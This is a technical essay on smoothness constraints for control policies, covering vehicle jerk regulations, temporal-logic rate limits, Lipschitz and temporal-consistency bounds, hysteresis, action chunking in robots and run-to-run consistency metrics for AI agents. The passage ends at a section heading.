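A single bad reading can break a hard limit, so researchers often report an average over the recording instead. Training penalties are similar because they add up over a run. Xie and colleagues describe penalising the difference between successive actions as the usual approach for walking robots, and note that the penalty often has to be small to avoid interfering with the task.

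Another common summary is the smoothness score, which Mysore and colleagues introduced and Hsu, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Image-Based Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness in Autonomous Miniature Car Racing*, restate as

*S* = (2 / (*n* *f*ₛ)) ∑ *M*ᵢ *f*ᵢ.

Any recorded signal is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and a Fourier transform finds the amplitude *M*ᵢ of the wave at each frequency *f*ᵢ. The score multiplies each amplitude by its frequency, so fast waves count for more, and adds up the results for all *n* frequencies. Lower scores mean smoother actions. The sampling rate is *f*ₛ. For a small racing car steered from camera images, Hsu and colleagues report that smoothness penalties in training lowered the score from 93.47 to 20.39 for steering and from 78.35 to 13.72 for speed. Scores depend on the units of the action, the length of the recording and the way the software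 scales amplitudes, so they are comparable only when all of these match.

These tests can give opposite results for the same recording. For example, two cars are each recorded for 100 seconds at ten steps per second. The first doesn't brake until halfway through, when its braking jumps to 8 m/s² in one step and stays there. The second brakes at either 0 or 1 m/s², chosen by a coin toss at every step. The thresholds below are illustrative, and the scores use true wave amplitudes.

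| Test | One jump to 8 m/s² | Constant jitter between 0 and 1 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Every change at most 1 m/s² | fails (8) | passes (1) |
| Average change at most 0.1 m/s² | passes (0.008) | fails (about 0.5) |
| Jerk averaged over any half second at most 5 m/s³ | fails (16) | passes (at most 2) |
| Smoothness score at most 0.01 | passes (0.006) | fails (about 0.014) |

The two tests that cover short stretches of time reject the jump, and the two that summarise the whole recording reject the jitter. If the first recording were ten times as long, its average change would fall to a tenth, but the passengers would feel the same jolt. A limit on each step or on a short window is therefore the right choice for preventing injuries from hard braking. The average and the score are better suited to problems that build up over time, such as a drone's motors overheating.

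The half-second test in the third row is a compromise between the two. It limits the average jerk, which is the change in acceleration over half a second divided by 0.5 s. A limit of 5 m/s³ therefore allows the acceleration to change by at most 2.5 m/s² in any half second, whether gradually or all at once. This makes the test less sensitive to noise than a limit at every instant. It also suits digital controllers, which hold each command until the next one, so their commands change in steps and the jerk at each step has no finite value.

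Averaging jerk over a window can also hide shaking. Suppose the car's sideways acceleration swings smoothly between +1 and −1 m/s², completing two full cycles per second. The jerk reaches 12.6 m/s³, but the acceleration returns to its starting value every half second, so the average jerk over a half-second window is zero. Averaging the absolute value of the jerk would give 8 m/s³ and reveal the shaking.

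### A rate limit as a formula

To check such a limit automatically, a verification program needs it in a formal language. Temporal logic is a family of notations for statements about how things develop over time, and signal temporal logic is the version for real-valued signals. Its operator **G**, short for "globally", means "at every time step". If *d*ₜ stands for *a*ₜ − *a*ₜ₋₁, the rate limit is

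**G** ( |*d*ₜ| ≤ *r* ).

For a recording, the logic gives both a verdict and a margin, which is the smallest value of *r* − |*d*ₜ| at any step. When the child steps out from behind the van and the braking goes 0, 0, 8, 8 m/s², a limit of 1 m/s² per step gives a margin of 1 − 8 = −7. A falsification program can use the margin to steer its search, since a trajectory with a small positive margin is a good starting point for finding one with a negative margin.

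At ten steps per second, the half-second limit on braking becomes **G** ( |*a*ₜ − *a*ₜ₋₅| ≤ 2.5 ). An engineer can guarantee the first formula by clipping each command to within *r* of the previous one.

As written, the rate limit applies in emergencies too, which lengthens the car's stopping distance. If *E* stands for "there is an emergency", the formula

**G** ( *E* or |*d*ₜ| ≤ *r* )

suspends the limit whenever *E* is true. The logic gives no help with defining *E*, and regulators have had to deal with the same problem.

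### The limits in force

The UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes vehicle regulations that many countries apply. Its *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that steer, accelerate and brake while a human driver remains responsible. It limits the "moving average over half a second of the lateral jerk generated by the system", which "shall not exceed 5 m/s³", both when keeping within a lane and when changing lanes. Jerk caused by a pothole or by the driver grabbing the wheel doesn't count. The clause doesn't specify whether the average takes the sign of the jerk into account. If it does, shaking would pass when its leftward and rightward jerk cancel out within each half-second.

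The Regulation defines "shall" as a requirement that the system must always meet, and "shall aim to" as one that may not always be appropriate or achievable. The jerk limit uses "shall", and its clause contains no exception for emergencies. A separate clause relaxes the usual limit of 3 m/s² on sideways acceleration, but not the jerk limit. It lets cars exceed 3 m/s², for example to avoid disturbing the traffic flow, if the system warns the driver and keeps to the speed limit, among other conditions.

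Regulation 171 uses such limits mainly to keep the driver in control. It requires the system's actions to remain controllable given the time a driver needs to react, and lists limiting the steering output as one way to achieve this. Suppose the system wrongly steers to one side on a straight road, with the jerk at 5 m/s³ until the sideways acceleration reaches 3 m/s². The car from the earlier examples, with 0.85 m to spare on each side, then crosses the lane line after about one second. If the acceleration jumps by 2.5 m/s² at the start, as the moving average permits, the car crosses after about 0.8 seconds. The driver would have less time without any limits, but an inattentive driver could easily fail to react in time in either case.

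Regulation 171's general rule for braking is that acceleration and deceleration must stay "manageable for the driver and surrounding traffic", except when the safety of the vehicle or of other road users requires harder braking. The rule gives no number for the ordinary case.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that drive within a lane by themselves for long periods, at up to 130 km/h. If another vehicle cuts in, the car must restore its following distance "without any harsh braking", "unless an emergency manoeuvre would become necessary". A lane change "shall aim to be one continuous movement" and to add no more than 1 m/s² of sideways acceleration. These clauses set no numerical limit on jerk. The regulation's stated reasons are that smooth following avoids disrupting the traffic flow and that stable motion within the lane avoids confusing other drivers.

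ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2014), an older industry standard for lane-keeping assistance, contains the same jerk figure as Regulation 171, but only as a recommendation. Sideways acceleration "shall not exceed" 3 m/s², while the half-second average of sideways jerk "should be limited to" 5 m/s³. In ISO standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The stated reason for both limits is that the driver should be able to use the system safely in all situations. Comfort isn't the stated reason for any of these jerk or braking clauses, although passengers presumably benefit from all of them.

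Regulators keep revising these texts. The United Nations lists amendments to Regulation 157 from 2024 and 2025. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) summarises one supplement, which concerns the system's status after a restart and the roads on which it may change lanes. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that a UN working party supported another proposal, about safety management, in September 2026. A document on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, listed changes to Regulation 171 for possible adoption in March 2025, and ISO has marked its standard for revision. Manufacturers need to check the current version before relying on these figures.

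Both UN regulations do contain a definition that could serve as the *E* in the formula. They treat a collision as imminent if braking at less than 5 m/s² can't avoid it. Regulation 171 uses this to make an exception during lane changes, when the system may otherwise slow the car by at most 2 m/s². For a stationary obstacle at distance *D*, a car at speed *v* must brake at *v*²/(2*D*) to stop in time, ignoring any delay, so *E* becomes

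*v*² / (2*D*) ≥ 5 m/s².

At 50 km/h, stopping for a child 15 m ahead requires a deceleration of 6.4 m/s², so the exception applies and the car may brake abruptly. If the child is 60 m ahead, the required deceleration is 1.6 m/s² and the rate limit stays in force. But the car relies on its sensors' estimate of *D*. If a faulty sensor reports an obstacle 15 m ahead on an empty road, the formula still gives 6.4 m/s² and the car may brake just as abruptly.

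## What does consistency across time steps mean, and how does it relate to the other constraints?

The regulators' emergency exception depends on how far away the obstacle is. A simpler test, which needs no definition of an emergency, is whether the controller has observed anything new. Temporal consistency is built on this test: if recent observations have changed little, the next action must be close to the last one. For every step *t* of every trajectory,

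if ‖*o*ₜ − *o*ₜ₋₁‖ + … + ‖*o*ₜ₋ₙ₊₁ − *o*ₜ₋ₙ‖ ≤ δ, then ‖*a*ₜ − *a*ₜ₋₁‖ ≤ ε.

The designer chooses δ, ε and the number *n* of recent changes to add up.

When the child steps out from behind the van, the obstacle distance changes by 45 m, so the requirement's condition isn't met and the car may brake at once. The car whose steering alternates between +0.5 and −0.5 degrees on constant readings violates the requirement for any ε below 1 degree. An action-rate limit strict enough to exclude this alternation would also slow the car's steering into a bend. Both runs past the parked van satisfy the requirement, because braking is constant within each run and temporal consistency doesn't limit differences between runs. A false reading from a faulty sensor also counts as a new observation, so the car may still brake hard for an obstacle that isn't there.

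Without the "if" condition, the requirement is an action-rate limit, which Kwak and Hwang call "temporal smoothness". If the requirement covered every pair of observations within δ of each other, including pairs that never occur in succession, it would be the tolerance from the discussion of Lipschitz bounds. A Lipschitz bound also covers every pair, but it permits a smaller change in action when the observations are closer together.

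A fixed threshold also allows the action to drift. With ε at 0.5 degrees, a controller with memory can add 0.4 degrees of steering at every step while its readings stay the same, and still satisfy the constraint all the way to full lock. A stricter version requires ‖*a*ₜ − *a*ₜ₋₁‖ ≤ *L*‖*o*ₜ − *o*ₜ₋₁‖ at every step, so constant readings must produce constant actions. But this also forbids the standard engineering technique of gradually increasing a correction for as long as an error lasts, which a controller can use to re-centre a car that a crosswind holds slightly off centre.

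### A racing program with a provable bound

*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* proves a property of this kind for a program that operates the accelerator of a simulated racing car. An algorithm found the program by imitating a neural network. If *r*ₜ is the engine-speed reading at step *t*, on a scale from 0 to 1, the program computes

*a*ₜ = 3.97(*c* − *r*ₜ) + 0.01 ∑ᵢ₌₀⁴ (*c* − *r*ₜ₋ᵢ) + 48.79(*r*ₜ₋₁ − *r*ₜ).

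The number *c* is a target engine speed. The first term responds to the current gap between target and reading, the second to the sum of the last five gaps, and the third to the latest change in the reading. This is a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller.

The program also has a branch that sets the target to 0.44 when the car's position reading is within 0.001 of the centre line, and to 0.40 otherwise. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2018), which uses the same simulator, the position is 0 on the centre line and passes 1 or −1 when the car leaves the track. On a track 10 m wide, the higher target applies only in a strip 1 cm wide.

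The proved property is that if the last six engine-speed readings changed by less than 0.006 in total, two successive accelerator commands differ by less than 0.49. The authors used automatic tools, but the program is short enough to check by hand. Let *d*ₜ = *r*ₜ − *r*ₜ₋₁. If the target stays the same, subtracting the formula for *a*ₜ₋₁ from the formula for *a*ₜ gives

*a*ₜ − *a*ₜ₋₁ = −52.77 *d*ₜ + 48.78 *d*ₜ₋₁ − 0.01(*d*ₜ₋₂ + *d*ₜ₋₃ + *d*ₜ₋₄).

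The largest coefficient is that of *d*ₜ, 3.97 + 48.79 + 0.01 = 52.77. The absolute values of the five changes sum to less than 0.006. The command would change most if *d*ₜ alone changed, so it changes by less than 52.77 × 0.006 ≈ 0.317.

The target may also switch between 0.40 and 0.44 at the same step. This adds 3.97 × 0.04 through the first term and 0.01 × 5 × 0.04 through the second, or about 0.161 altogether. The total is about 0.477, just under the proved bound of 0.49.

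The calculation also shows why the condition has to cover several readings. Suppose that the engine speed rose by 0.1 one step ago and has not changed since. The latest change in speed is zero, yet the formula's output changes by 4.9 because the third term has dropped back to zero. The formula printed in the paper misses this effect if its index counts forward in time. It then adds up the changes after the first of the two actions but omits the change before it, which the program multiplies by 48.78. The paper's explanation in words refers to the last six readings, and the hand calculation confirms that version.

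This program has no finite Lipschitz constant, like the steering command rounded to half degrees, because at a fixed engine speed its command jumps by 0.161 at the edge of the central strip. The program still satisfies the property, which limits the size of the jump rather than the ratio of the change in output to the change in input. The property places no condition on the position reading, so it holds however the car moves sideways.

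A designer who insisted on a Lipschitz bound would have to reject the program or remove its branch. The paper includes a search restricted to programs without branches. On Aalborg, the harder of the two training tracks, the best such program took 2:45.13 per lap, compared with 2:38.87 for the program with the branch. On the easier track, the two search results differed by 0.04 seconds. The jump may have saved about six seconds a lap on Aalborg, but it made almost no difference on the easier track.

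### How gentle is a change of 0.49?

The limit of 0.49 is less than half a percent of the formula's output range, which runs from about −54 to 53, but the simulator clips the command before using it. *Orthogonal Policy Gradient and Autonomous Driving Application* (2018) lists the accelerator's range as 0 (no gas) to 1 (full gas), so the property allows the pedal to move through almost half its travel in one step. Clipping alone would limit each move to 1.

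*Simulated Car Racing Championship* (Loiacono, Cardamone and Lanzi, 2013) describes the simulator's competition version, in which a step lasts about 20 milliseconds. The condition therefore covers a tenth of a second, during which the engine-speed reading may change by up to 0.6% of its range. At that rate, engine speed would take almost 17 seconds to rise from the bottom of the range to the top. The guarantee therefore applies to a car cruising at nearly constant engine speed, but not to one accelerating hard.

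It also allows the output to flicker while it applies. If the car weaves in and out of the central strip, the formula's output can change by 0.16 at every step even if engine speed stays constant.

The guarantee also doesn't hold when a sensor fails. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* includes a test in which the engine-speed and position sensors intermittently returned nothing. With a 50% chance of blocking, the program's car covered 1,976 m on the easier track before crashing, and the neural network's car covered 21 m. On Aalborg the distances were 1,477 m and 71 m. If a missing reading counts as zero, the engine speed appears to fall from about 0.44 to 0, and the third term alone comes to more than twenty times full throttle. The program's better result can't be credited to the proof, because the proof's condition fails when readings are missing.

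*Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) gives a weaker guarantee for a later program. Z3, a general-purpose logic solver, proved in 0.49 seconds that if the last six engine-speed readings change by less than 0.003 in total, the accelerator command changes by less than 0.63. The condition is twice as strict as before, yet the permitted change is larger. The program's coefficients are 3.54, 0.03 and 53.39, and its target switches between 0.39 and 0.45. If the middle term again covers five readings, the same hand calculation gives 0.171 for the change in engine speed and 0.221 for the target switch, or about 0.39 in total. A solver only checks the bound it is given, so 0.63 may be looser simply because nobody looked for a tighter bound.

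### The steering bound and the lap times

The 2018 paper's bound of 0.11 for steering, which rests on the same condition applied to position readings, is harder to accept. The steering program printed alongside the accelerator program has the same form, with coefficients 0.97, 0.05 and 49.98 and a target of 0. The coefficients add up to 51, which gives a bound of 51 × 0.006 = 0.306. If the readings are steady and then shift by 0.005, this program changes its steering by 0.255, which contradicts the published claim. The steering program printed for the easier track has a bound of 0.285, which is also above 0.11. The verified program may have had smaller coefficients than the printed one.

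In the simulator, a steering command of 1 turns the wheels by 21 degrees. A bound of 0.306 therefore allows about 6.4 degrees in one step, in response to a sideways movement of 3 cm on a track 10 m wide.

The measured steering still clearly favours the program. On Aalborg, the standard deviation of the program's steering was 0.25, compared with 0.90 for the neural network. Commands lie between −1 and 1, so the maximum standard deviation is 1, which would require full lock to one side for half the race and to the other side for the other half. To reach 0.90, the network must have steered beyond 80% of full lock in nearly half of all steps.

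The network was faster, however. It took 54.27 seconds per lap on the easier track and 1:49.66 on Aalborg, while the program took 1:01.56 (13% longer) and 2:38.87 (45% longer). The 2018 paper also reports that the program completed four tracks it hadn't trained on, while the network crashed on all of them.

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the low speed was responsible for this rather than the use of a program. They retrained networks with half the original reward for forward speed. Only 13 of 30 learned to complete the easier track, and only 4 of 15 learned to complete Aalborg. But about 70 to 75% of the 13 also finished each of two unfamiliar tracks, and all 4 trained on Aalborg finished both of their unfamiliar tracks. Those 4 averaged 2:24 per lap on Aalborg, faster than the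 program. The experiment concerns crashes and lap times, so it doesn't show whether caution would also have smoothed the networks' steering. Still, it is a good reason not to attribute the program's smoothness entirely to its form.

### Movement and noise

The condition in temporal consistency refers to observations, which combine real movement with sensor error. The formula of Ahn and colleagues, d*a*/d*t* = *J*(d*s*/d*t* + dε/d*t*), separates the two, with ε now standing for the sensor error. The length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, so

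‖d*a*/d*t*‖ ≤ ‖*J* d*s*/d*t*‖ + ‖*J*‖ ‖dε/d*t*‖.

The first term depends only on the controller's sensitivity in the direction of movement, while the second depends on its greatest sensitivity in any direction. Replacing the first term with ‖*J*‖ ‖d*s*/d*t*‖ gives a looser bound, which a designer can control with a Lipschitz limit alone. According to Ahn and colleagues, most methods that build smoothness into the network's structure are designed to limit this looser bound.

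The difference between the two bounds can be large. The earlier controller, *a* = −(3*y* + 4θ), has a Lipschitz constant of 5. If the car drifts right at 0.4 m/s while its heading turns left at 0.3 degrees per second, the two effects cancel, since 3 × 0.4 = 4 × 0.3, and the steering doesn't change. Even without noise, the looser bound allows the steering to change by 5 × √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 2.5 degrees per second.

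Comparing changes per step is more useful for a digital controller, because sensor error can jump between readings. An error of length at most 0.01 can change by up to 0.02 between readings, which moves this controller's steering by up to 0.1 degrees. At ten steps per second, movement at a speed of 0.5 in the worst direction changes the steering by 0.25 degrees per step. At a hundred steps per second, the same movement changes it by only 0.025 degrees per step, while the error can still change it by up to 0.1. Running the same controller faster therefore makes noise a larger share of each change in action.

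On noise-free trajectories, a temporal consistency requirement restricts the controller only along the paths the system follows. With noise, successive readings can differ in any direction, so the requirement covers many more pairs of readings. For a controller without memory, temporal consistency would amount to the tolerance if any two readings within δ of each other could occur in succession.

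### States that share a successor

Many training methods penalise the difference between actions at consecutive states. Such a penalty seems to leave the controller free in every other direction, but Ahn and colleagues prove that it also restricts some pairs of states that never follow each other. Let *L*ₜ be the average of ‖π(*s*) − π(*s*′)‖² over all transitions from a state *s* to its successor *s*′. Now pick a successor *s*′ and independently draw two states, *u* and *v*, from those that can precede it, each as often as it does so. Let *L*ₛ be the average of ‖π(*u*) − π(*v*)‖². The result is

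*L*ₛ ≤ 2*L*ₜ.

To prove it, fix *s*′ and let *m* be the average action over the states that precede it. The average squared distance from a set of points to any fixed point is their variance plus the squared distance from their mean to that point, so

average of ‖π(*u*) − π(*s*′)‖² = average of ‖π(*u*) − *m*‖² + ‖*m* − π(*s*′)‖².

Because *u* and *v* are independent, the average of ‖π(*u*) − π(*v*)‖² is twice the variance. Half of that average can't exceed the left-hand side above, since ‖*m* − π(*s*′)‖² is never negative. Averaging over all successors *s*′ completes the proof.

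Suppose that two equally likely states lead to *s*′, with actions 1 and 3, and that the action at *s*′ is 2. The squared difference in actions is 1 along both transitions, so *L*ₜ is 1. Two independent draws pick different states half the time, and the squared difference between their actions is then 4, so *L*ₛ is 2 and the bound holds with equality. If the action at *s*′ were 5 instead, *L*ₜ would be 10 and *L*ₛ would still be 2.

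A hard limit has a similar consequence, but without averaging. If the action changes by at most *r* on every possible transition, then π(*u*) and π(*v*) are each within *r* of π(*s*′), and so within 2*r* of each other.

The bound on *L*ₛ is weaker than it may look. It concerns averages, so the penalty can be small even when two rarely visited states differ greatly. It also applies only to states that share a successor. The cart without delay, with *u* = −5*x*, halves its position at every step, so each position has exactly one predecessor. The two states being compared are then always the same, *L*ₛ is zero, and the bound imposes no constraint. During training, the random variation that many algorithms add to actions creates some overlap between the successors of different states.

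States that share a successor need not be close. With *u* = −10*x*, the cart reaches zero in one step from anywhere, so +1 m and −1 m share a successor. The penalty then favours similar commands at these two positions, although the commands should have opposite signs. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't by itself imply low sensitivity to small input changes, but they hypothesise that in many continuous systems nearby states often share possible successors.

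They tested this in simulation. For a one-legged hopping robot, they compared the actions taken in states from different runs whose successor states were nearly identical. With one training algorithm, the average squared difference was 0.384 without their penalty and 0.006 with it. This drop doesn't show that the penalty works by the proposed mechanism, because a controller that varied its actions less everywhere would also score lower. They also tested sensitivity more directly by adding noise to the observations, and found it comparable to that of several methods that penalise it explicitly, with one exception. When they widened the overlap by adding noise to the successor states, sensitivity fell further, but so did task performance.

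Kwak and Hwang instead group states that share a predecessor, which does guarantee that the states are close. They assume that random disturbances have size at most σ and that changing the disturbance changes the next state by at most *K* times as much. Two disturbances differ by at most 2σ, so two states that can follow the same state and action are at most 2*K*σ apart. For example, if gusts can move a car by up to 2 cm in either direction during a step, its possible next positions all lie within 4 cm of each other.

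### Which constraint implies which

The table below shows which constraints imply which others. When the action is an acceleration that the machine carries out exactly, a jerk limit replaces the action-rate limit.

| Implication | Assumption needed | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Action-rate limit *r* implies temporal consistency with ε = *r* | None | The implication always holds |
| Temporal consistency implies an action-rate limit *r* = ε | Observations never change by more than δ over the recent steps that the condition covers | A child steps out, the reported distance falls by 45 m, and braking jumps from 0 to 8 m/s² |
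| Lipschitz bound *L* implies temporal consistency with ε = *L*δ | The action depends only on the current observation | A controller that always returns minus its last action has a constant of 1 in that input, but alternates between +0.5 and −0.5 degrees on constant readings |
| Temporal consistency implies a Lipschitz bound | The requirement limits the ratio of the changes, any two nearby readings can occur in succession, and the set of readings is convex | The racing program meets its bound of 0.49 but jumps at the edge of the central strip |
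| Lipschitz bound *L* implies an action-rate limit *r* = *LD* | The action depends only on the current observation, which changes by at most *D* per step | Braking that rises by less than 0.2 m/s² per metre of lost distance still jumps by 8 m/s² when the child appears |
| Action-rate limit implies a Lipschitz bound | No assumption about which readings occur is enough, because jumps smaller than *r* always pass | Steering jumps by 20 degrees at 3 m off centre, where the car never goes |

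## What replaces smoothness when the output is a plan, a discrete choice or text?

Every constraint so far assumes that two actions can differ by a small amount. Steering angles can, but many controllers choose from a list of separate options, such as "cruise", "follow" and "stop". We can still apply a Lipschitz bound if we set the distance between any two different options to 1. With *L* at 10 per metre, two distance readings less than 0.1 m apart must then lead to the same option, because their outputs must differ by less than 1. Moving from 60 m to 15 m in steps of 0.05 m never changes the option, so the controller must choose the same option at both distances. A larger *L* only means that the steps must be smaller. On any connected set of inputs, the only controllers with a finite Lipschitz constant are those that always choose the same option.

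An action-rate limit has a similar problem, because a limit below 1 forbids every switch and a limit of 1 or more forbids none. Limiting changes in the network's confidence score for each option, as is done for classifiers, doesn't prevent sudden switches either. If the controller picks the option with the highest score, and "cruise" has 0.501 and "follow" has 0.499, a tiny change in the scores can reverse the choice.

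Text also lacks an agreed measure of distance. "Approve the refund" and "Do not approve the refund" differ by two words but mean opposite things, while "Decline the request" shares almost no words with the second sentence and means much the same. Edit distance therefore places the opposite pair closer together than the similar pair. Comparing meanings requires another model, and the specification then depends on that model's output.

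### Hysteresis and dwell time

For discrete choices, engineers limit when and how often the choice may change, instead of by how much. Suppose the car follows the vehicle ahead whenever the measured gap is below 40 m and cruises whenever it is above. The true gap stays at 40 m, but the sensor errs by up to 1 m. Readings of 40.6, 39.5, 40.3, 39.8, 40.9 and 39.2 m make the car change mode five times in half a second. Engineers call this chattering. It typically strains and wears mechanical parts, according to *Twenty Hopf-like bifurcations in piecewise-smooth dynamical systems* (2019).

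Hysteresis replaces the single threshold with two. The car starts following when a reading falls below 38.5 m, returns to cruising when a reading rises above 41.5 m, and otherwise keeps its current mode. None of the six readings crosses either threshold, so the chattering stops. More generally, while the true gap is constant, all readings lie within 2 m of each other. The thresholds are 3 m apart, so the readings can't fall below one and rise above the other, and the car changes mode at most once.

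This adds some delay. If the gap is shrinking at 5 m/s, it takes 0.3 seconds to fall from 40 m to 38.5 m. At 0.5 m/s it takes 3 seconds, but in both cases the car has come only 1.5 m closer. The designer can move the delay to the less dangerous switch by setting the thresholds at 40 and 43 m. The car then starts following as early as it did originally, but keeps following a little longer once the gap has opened up.

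A minimum dwell time, which *Convergence Rate of Nonlinear Switched Systems* (2015) defines as a lower bound on the time between two switches, limits chattering. With a dwell time of 1 second, the car could change mode only once in that half second. But a car that has just returned to cruising then can't change mode again for a full second, and if the gap is shrinking at 15 m/s, it shrinks by 15 m in that time. *Robust output stabilization* (2009) argues for hysteresis instead because, in general, a system can move into any range of outputs before the dwell time ends and a switch is allowed.

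An average dwell time is less strict, allowing at most *N*₀ + τ/δ switches in any period of length τ. With *N*₀ = 2 and δ = 5 seconds, the car may switch twice in immediate succession, but a third switch must come at least 5 seconds after the first. A car that has just started cruising can therefore respond at once when another vehicle cuts in.

Hysteresis can itself guarantee a dwell time, because the signal has to cross an interval of finite length at finite speed before the next switch (*Stability of quantized time-delay nonlinear systems*, 2008). In the example, the thresholds are 3 m apart and noise can account for 2 m of that, so the true gap must change by at least 1 m. At no more than 5 m/s, this takes at least 0.2 seconds. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves a similar result for thresholds whose spacing varies with the state, where the narrowest spacing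 determines the guarantee. But when another car cuts in, the gap jumps and the argument no longer applies. *Uniting Control for Finite Time Stabilization of Nonlinear Detectable Systems* (2013) adds an explicit dwell time to a hysteresis zone because the zone alone may not prevent fast switching.

Measurement delay, like noise, can cause chattering. *Chatter Avoidance in Delayed Feedback Attitude Control with MRP Shadow Set Switching* (2015) describes a tumbling spacecraft whose controller switches between two sets of coordinates for the craft's orientation. The delay made the controller switch back and forth, and a boundary layer around the switching point stopped this.

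Even with a perfect sensor, hysteresis can leave a slow oscillation. If following widens the gap by 1 m/s and cruising narrows it by 1 m/s, the gap keeps moving between 38.5 and 41.5 m, and the car changes mode every 3 seconds. Moving the thresholds further apart makes the mode changes less frequent but the swings in the gap larger.

### When a plan contradicts the previous one

Many robots now output a sequence of future actions. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023) calls this action chunking. Every *k* steps, the controller receives an observation, generates the next *k* actions and executes them in order. With *k* = 100, a task of 400 steps takes 4 decisions instead of 400, so errors have fewer chances to compound. The actions within one plan are consistent with each other, but *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) points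 out that jumps often occur where one plan replaces another.

*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives the example of an arm approaching an obstacle, where the old plan goes above it and the new plan goes below. Suppose that for the next three steps the old plan sets heights of 10, 12 and 14 cm above the obstacle's centre, and the new plan sets heights the same distances below it. The plans differ by 20, 24 and 28 cm, or 24 cm on average. If the robot changes plans after the first step, its commanded height drops 22 cm in one step, from +10 to −12 cm.

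In general, let *a*ₜ|old and *a*ₜ|new be the actions that the two plans contain for step *t*. If the robot changes plans at step *t*, the triangle inequality gives

‖*a*ₜ|new − *a*ₜ₋₁|old‖ ≤ ‖*a*ₜ|new − *a*ₜ|old‖ + ‖*a*ₜ|old − *a*ₜ₋₁|old‖.

The first term on the right is the disagreement between the plans, and the second is the change already in the old plan. If each plan obeys an action-rate limit *r* and successive plans disagree by at most *D*, the executed actions change by at most *r* + *D* per step. In the example, *r* is 2 cm and *D* at the moment of switching is 24 cm, so the bound is 26 cm.

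Low disagreement between successive plans isn't always good. The plan should change if the obstacle moves, and a robot that never replans has no successive plans to disagree. According to Black and colleagues, executing more of each plan before replanning slows a robot's response to new information, but replanning often gives it more opportunities to jump between strategies.

### Averaging plans and real-time chunking

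One remedy is temporal ensembling, in which the robot replans at every step and executes a weighted average of the actions its recent plans contain for that step. *Waypoint-Based Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2023) gives the weight of prediction *i* as exp(−*mi*). Averaging works well when the plans differ only by small errors, since a height between 10 and 11 cm is as good as either, but badly when they take different routes. If one plan passes 12 cm above an obstacle's centre and another passes 12 cm below it, then with *m* = 0.1 their weights are 1 and 0.905, and the average height is 0.6 cm from the centre, so averaging removes the jump between plans but makes the arm hit the obstacle.

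Real-time chunking, which Black and colleagues introduced, makes the new plan continue the old one. The robot keeps executing the old plan while the network computes the next. If this takes *d* steps, the time for the first *d* actions of the new plan will have passed when it is ready. The method sets those actions to the ones the robot will have executed from the old plan, and the network fills in the rest to match, as image software fills a hole in a photograph. The method requires a network that builds a plan by refining random noise in several rounds. In each round, the method pushes the draft towards the old plan.

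The push is weaker for actions further in the future. In a plan of 16 actions with *d* = 4, where the last 5 actions lie beyond the end of the old plan, the first four actions get a weight of 1. The weight then falls to 0.71 for the fifth action, 0.19 for the eighth, 0.01 for the eleventh and 0 for the last five. The arm tends to stay on the route it has begun, and the later actions can still change in response to new observations.

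Black and colleagues first tested real-time chunking on 12 simulated tasks that involve throwing, catching and balancing. It performed best under delay. Temporal ensembling did poorly even without delay, because the average of two valid actions was often not valid. They then ran 480 trials with a two-armed robot on six real tasks, including lighting a candle with a match and plugging in a network cable. Each plan covered one second, and some trials added 100 or 200 milliseconds of artificial delay. With real-time chunking, the robot worked just as fast under the added delay, but when it paused to compute each plan, it slowed steadily as the delay grew. With both versions of temporal ensembling, the added delay made the robot oscillate so violently that it triggered its protective stop.

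These results mainly measure progress on the tasks. The direct comparison of smoothness covers only the movement of one shoulder joint during the first ten seconds of a match-lighting run. The method also increases the time needed to compute a plan from 76 to 97 milliseconds. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* criticises this added latency. It instead trains the network in advance to cope with delay, and reports that this works consistently better.

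*Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* (2026) defines real-time execution as always having an action ready when the robot needs one, and notes that this doesn't depend on how smooth the actions are or how quickly they respond to new observations. A robot can therefore meet this definition even if each new plan contradicts the last.

### Agreement between runs of an AI agent

A user can run an AI agent that handles refund requests several times on the same request and compare the results, even though the agent has no steering signal to smooth. The outcome consistency score of Rabanser and colleagues, (2*p* − 1)² for a success rate *p*, compares runs by whether they succeed or fail. With only five runs per task, the score slightly overstates the consistency of unreliable agents. An agent that succeeds half the time at random should score 0 but averages 0.2, because five runs never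 split evenly and sometimes all agree.

Rabanser and colleagues also compare the agent's actions between runs. One score compares how often each type of action occurs in two runs. Another compares the order of actions. It is 1 minus the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence. Suppose one run goes "search, open, refund" and another goes "open, search, refund". The runs contain the same actions, so the first score is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two substitutions, so the second score is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. The agents generally did better on the first score than on the second, which means they chose similar actions but varied the order.

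To test robustness to wording, Rabanser and colleagues had a language model rephrase each task five times, with the kinds of typos and abbreviations real users produce. The score is the agent's accuracy on the rephrased tasks divided by its accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. Because the score compares average accuracy, it can miss changes in individual answers. An agent that solves only the first half of the original tasks and only the second half of the rephrased ones still scores 1.

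Accuracy can rise much faster than consistency. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports that GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had 60.3% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.795 on 26 airline customer-service tasks. For GPT-5.5, released four months later, Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists 79.5% accuracy and a consistency of 0.829. A single task going from three successes in five runs to five would raise consistency by about as much. Robustness to rewording improved more clearly, from 0.872 to 1.

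### Consistently wrong

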